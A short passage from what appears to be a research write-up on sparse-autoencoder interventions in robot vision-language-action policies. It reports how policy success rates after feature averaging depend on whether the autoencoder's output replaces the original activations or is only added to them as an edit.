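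The collapse after averaging also depends on how the researchers write the result back into the network. The figures in the table come from replacing the original activations entirely. When the researchers added only the autoencoder's edit to the original activations, as Jin and colleagues did, success in single-layer comparisons rose from 0% to 73.3% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 2.0% to 82.0% for GR00T N1.5 and from 3.3% to 100% for X-VLA. The researchers did not report this comparison for π0.5. Adding only the edit preserves the original differences between tokens, so a policy can succeed even if the averaged features have lost them.
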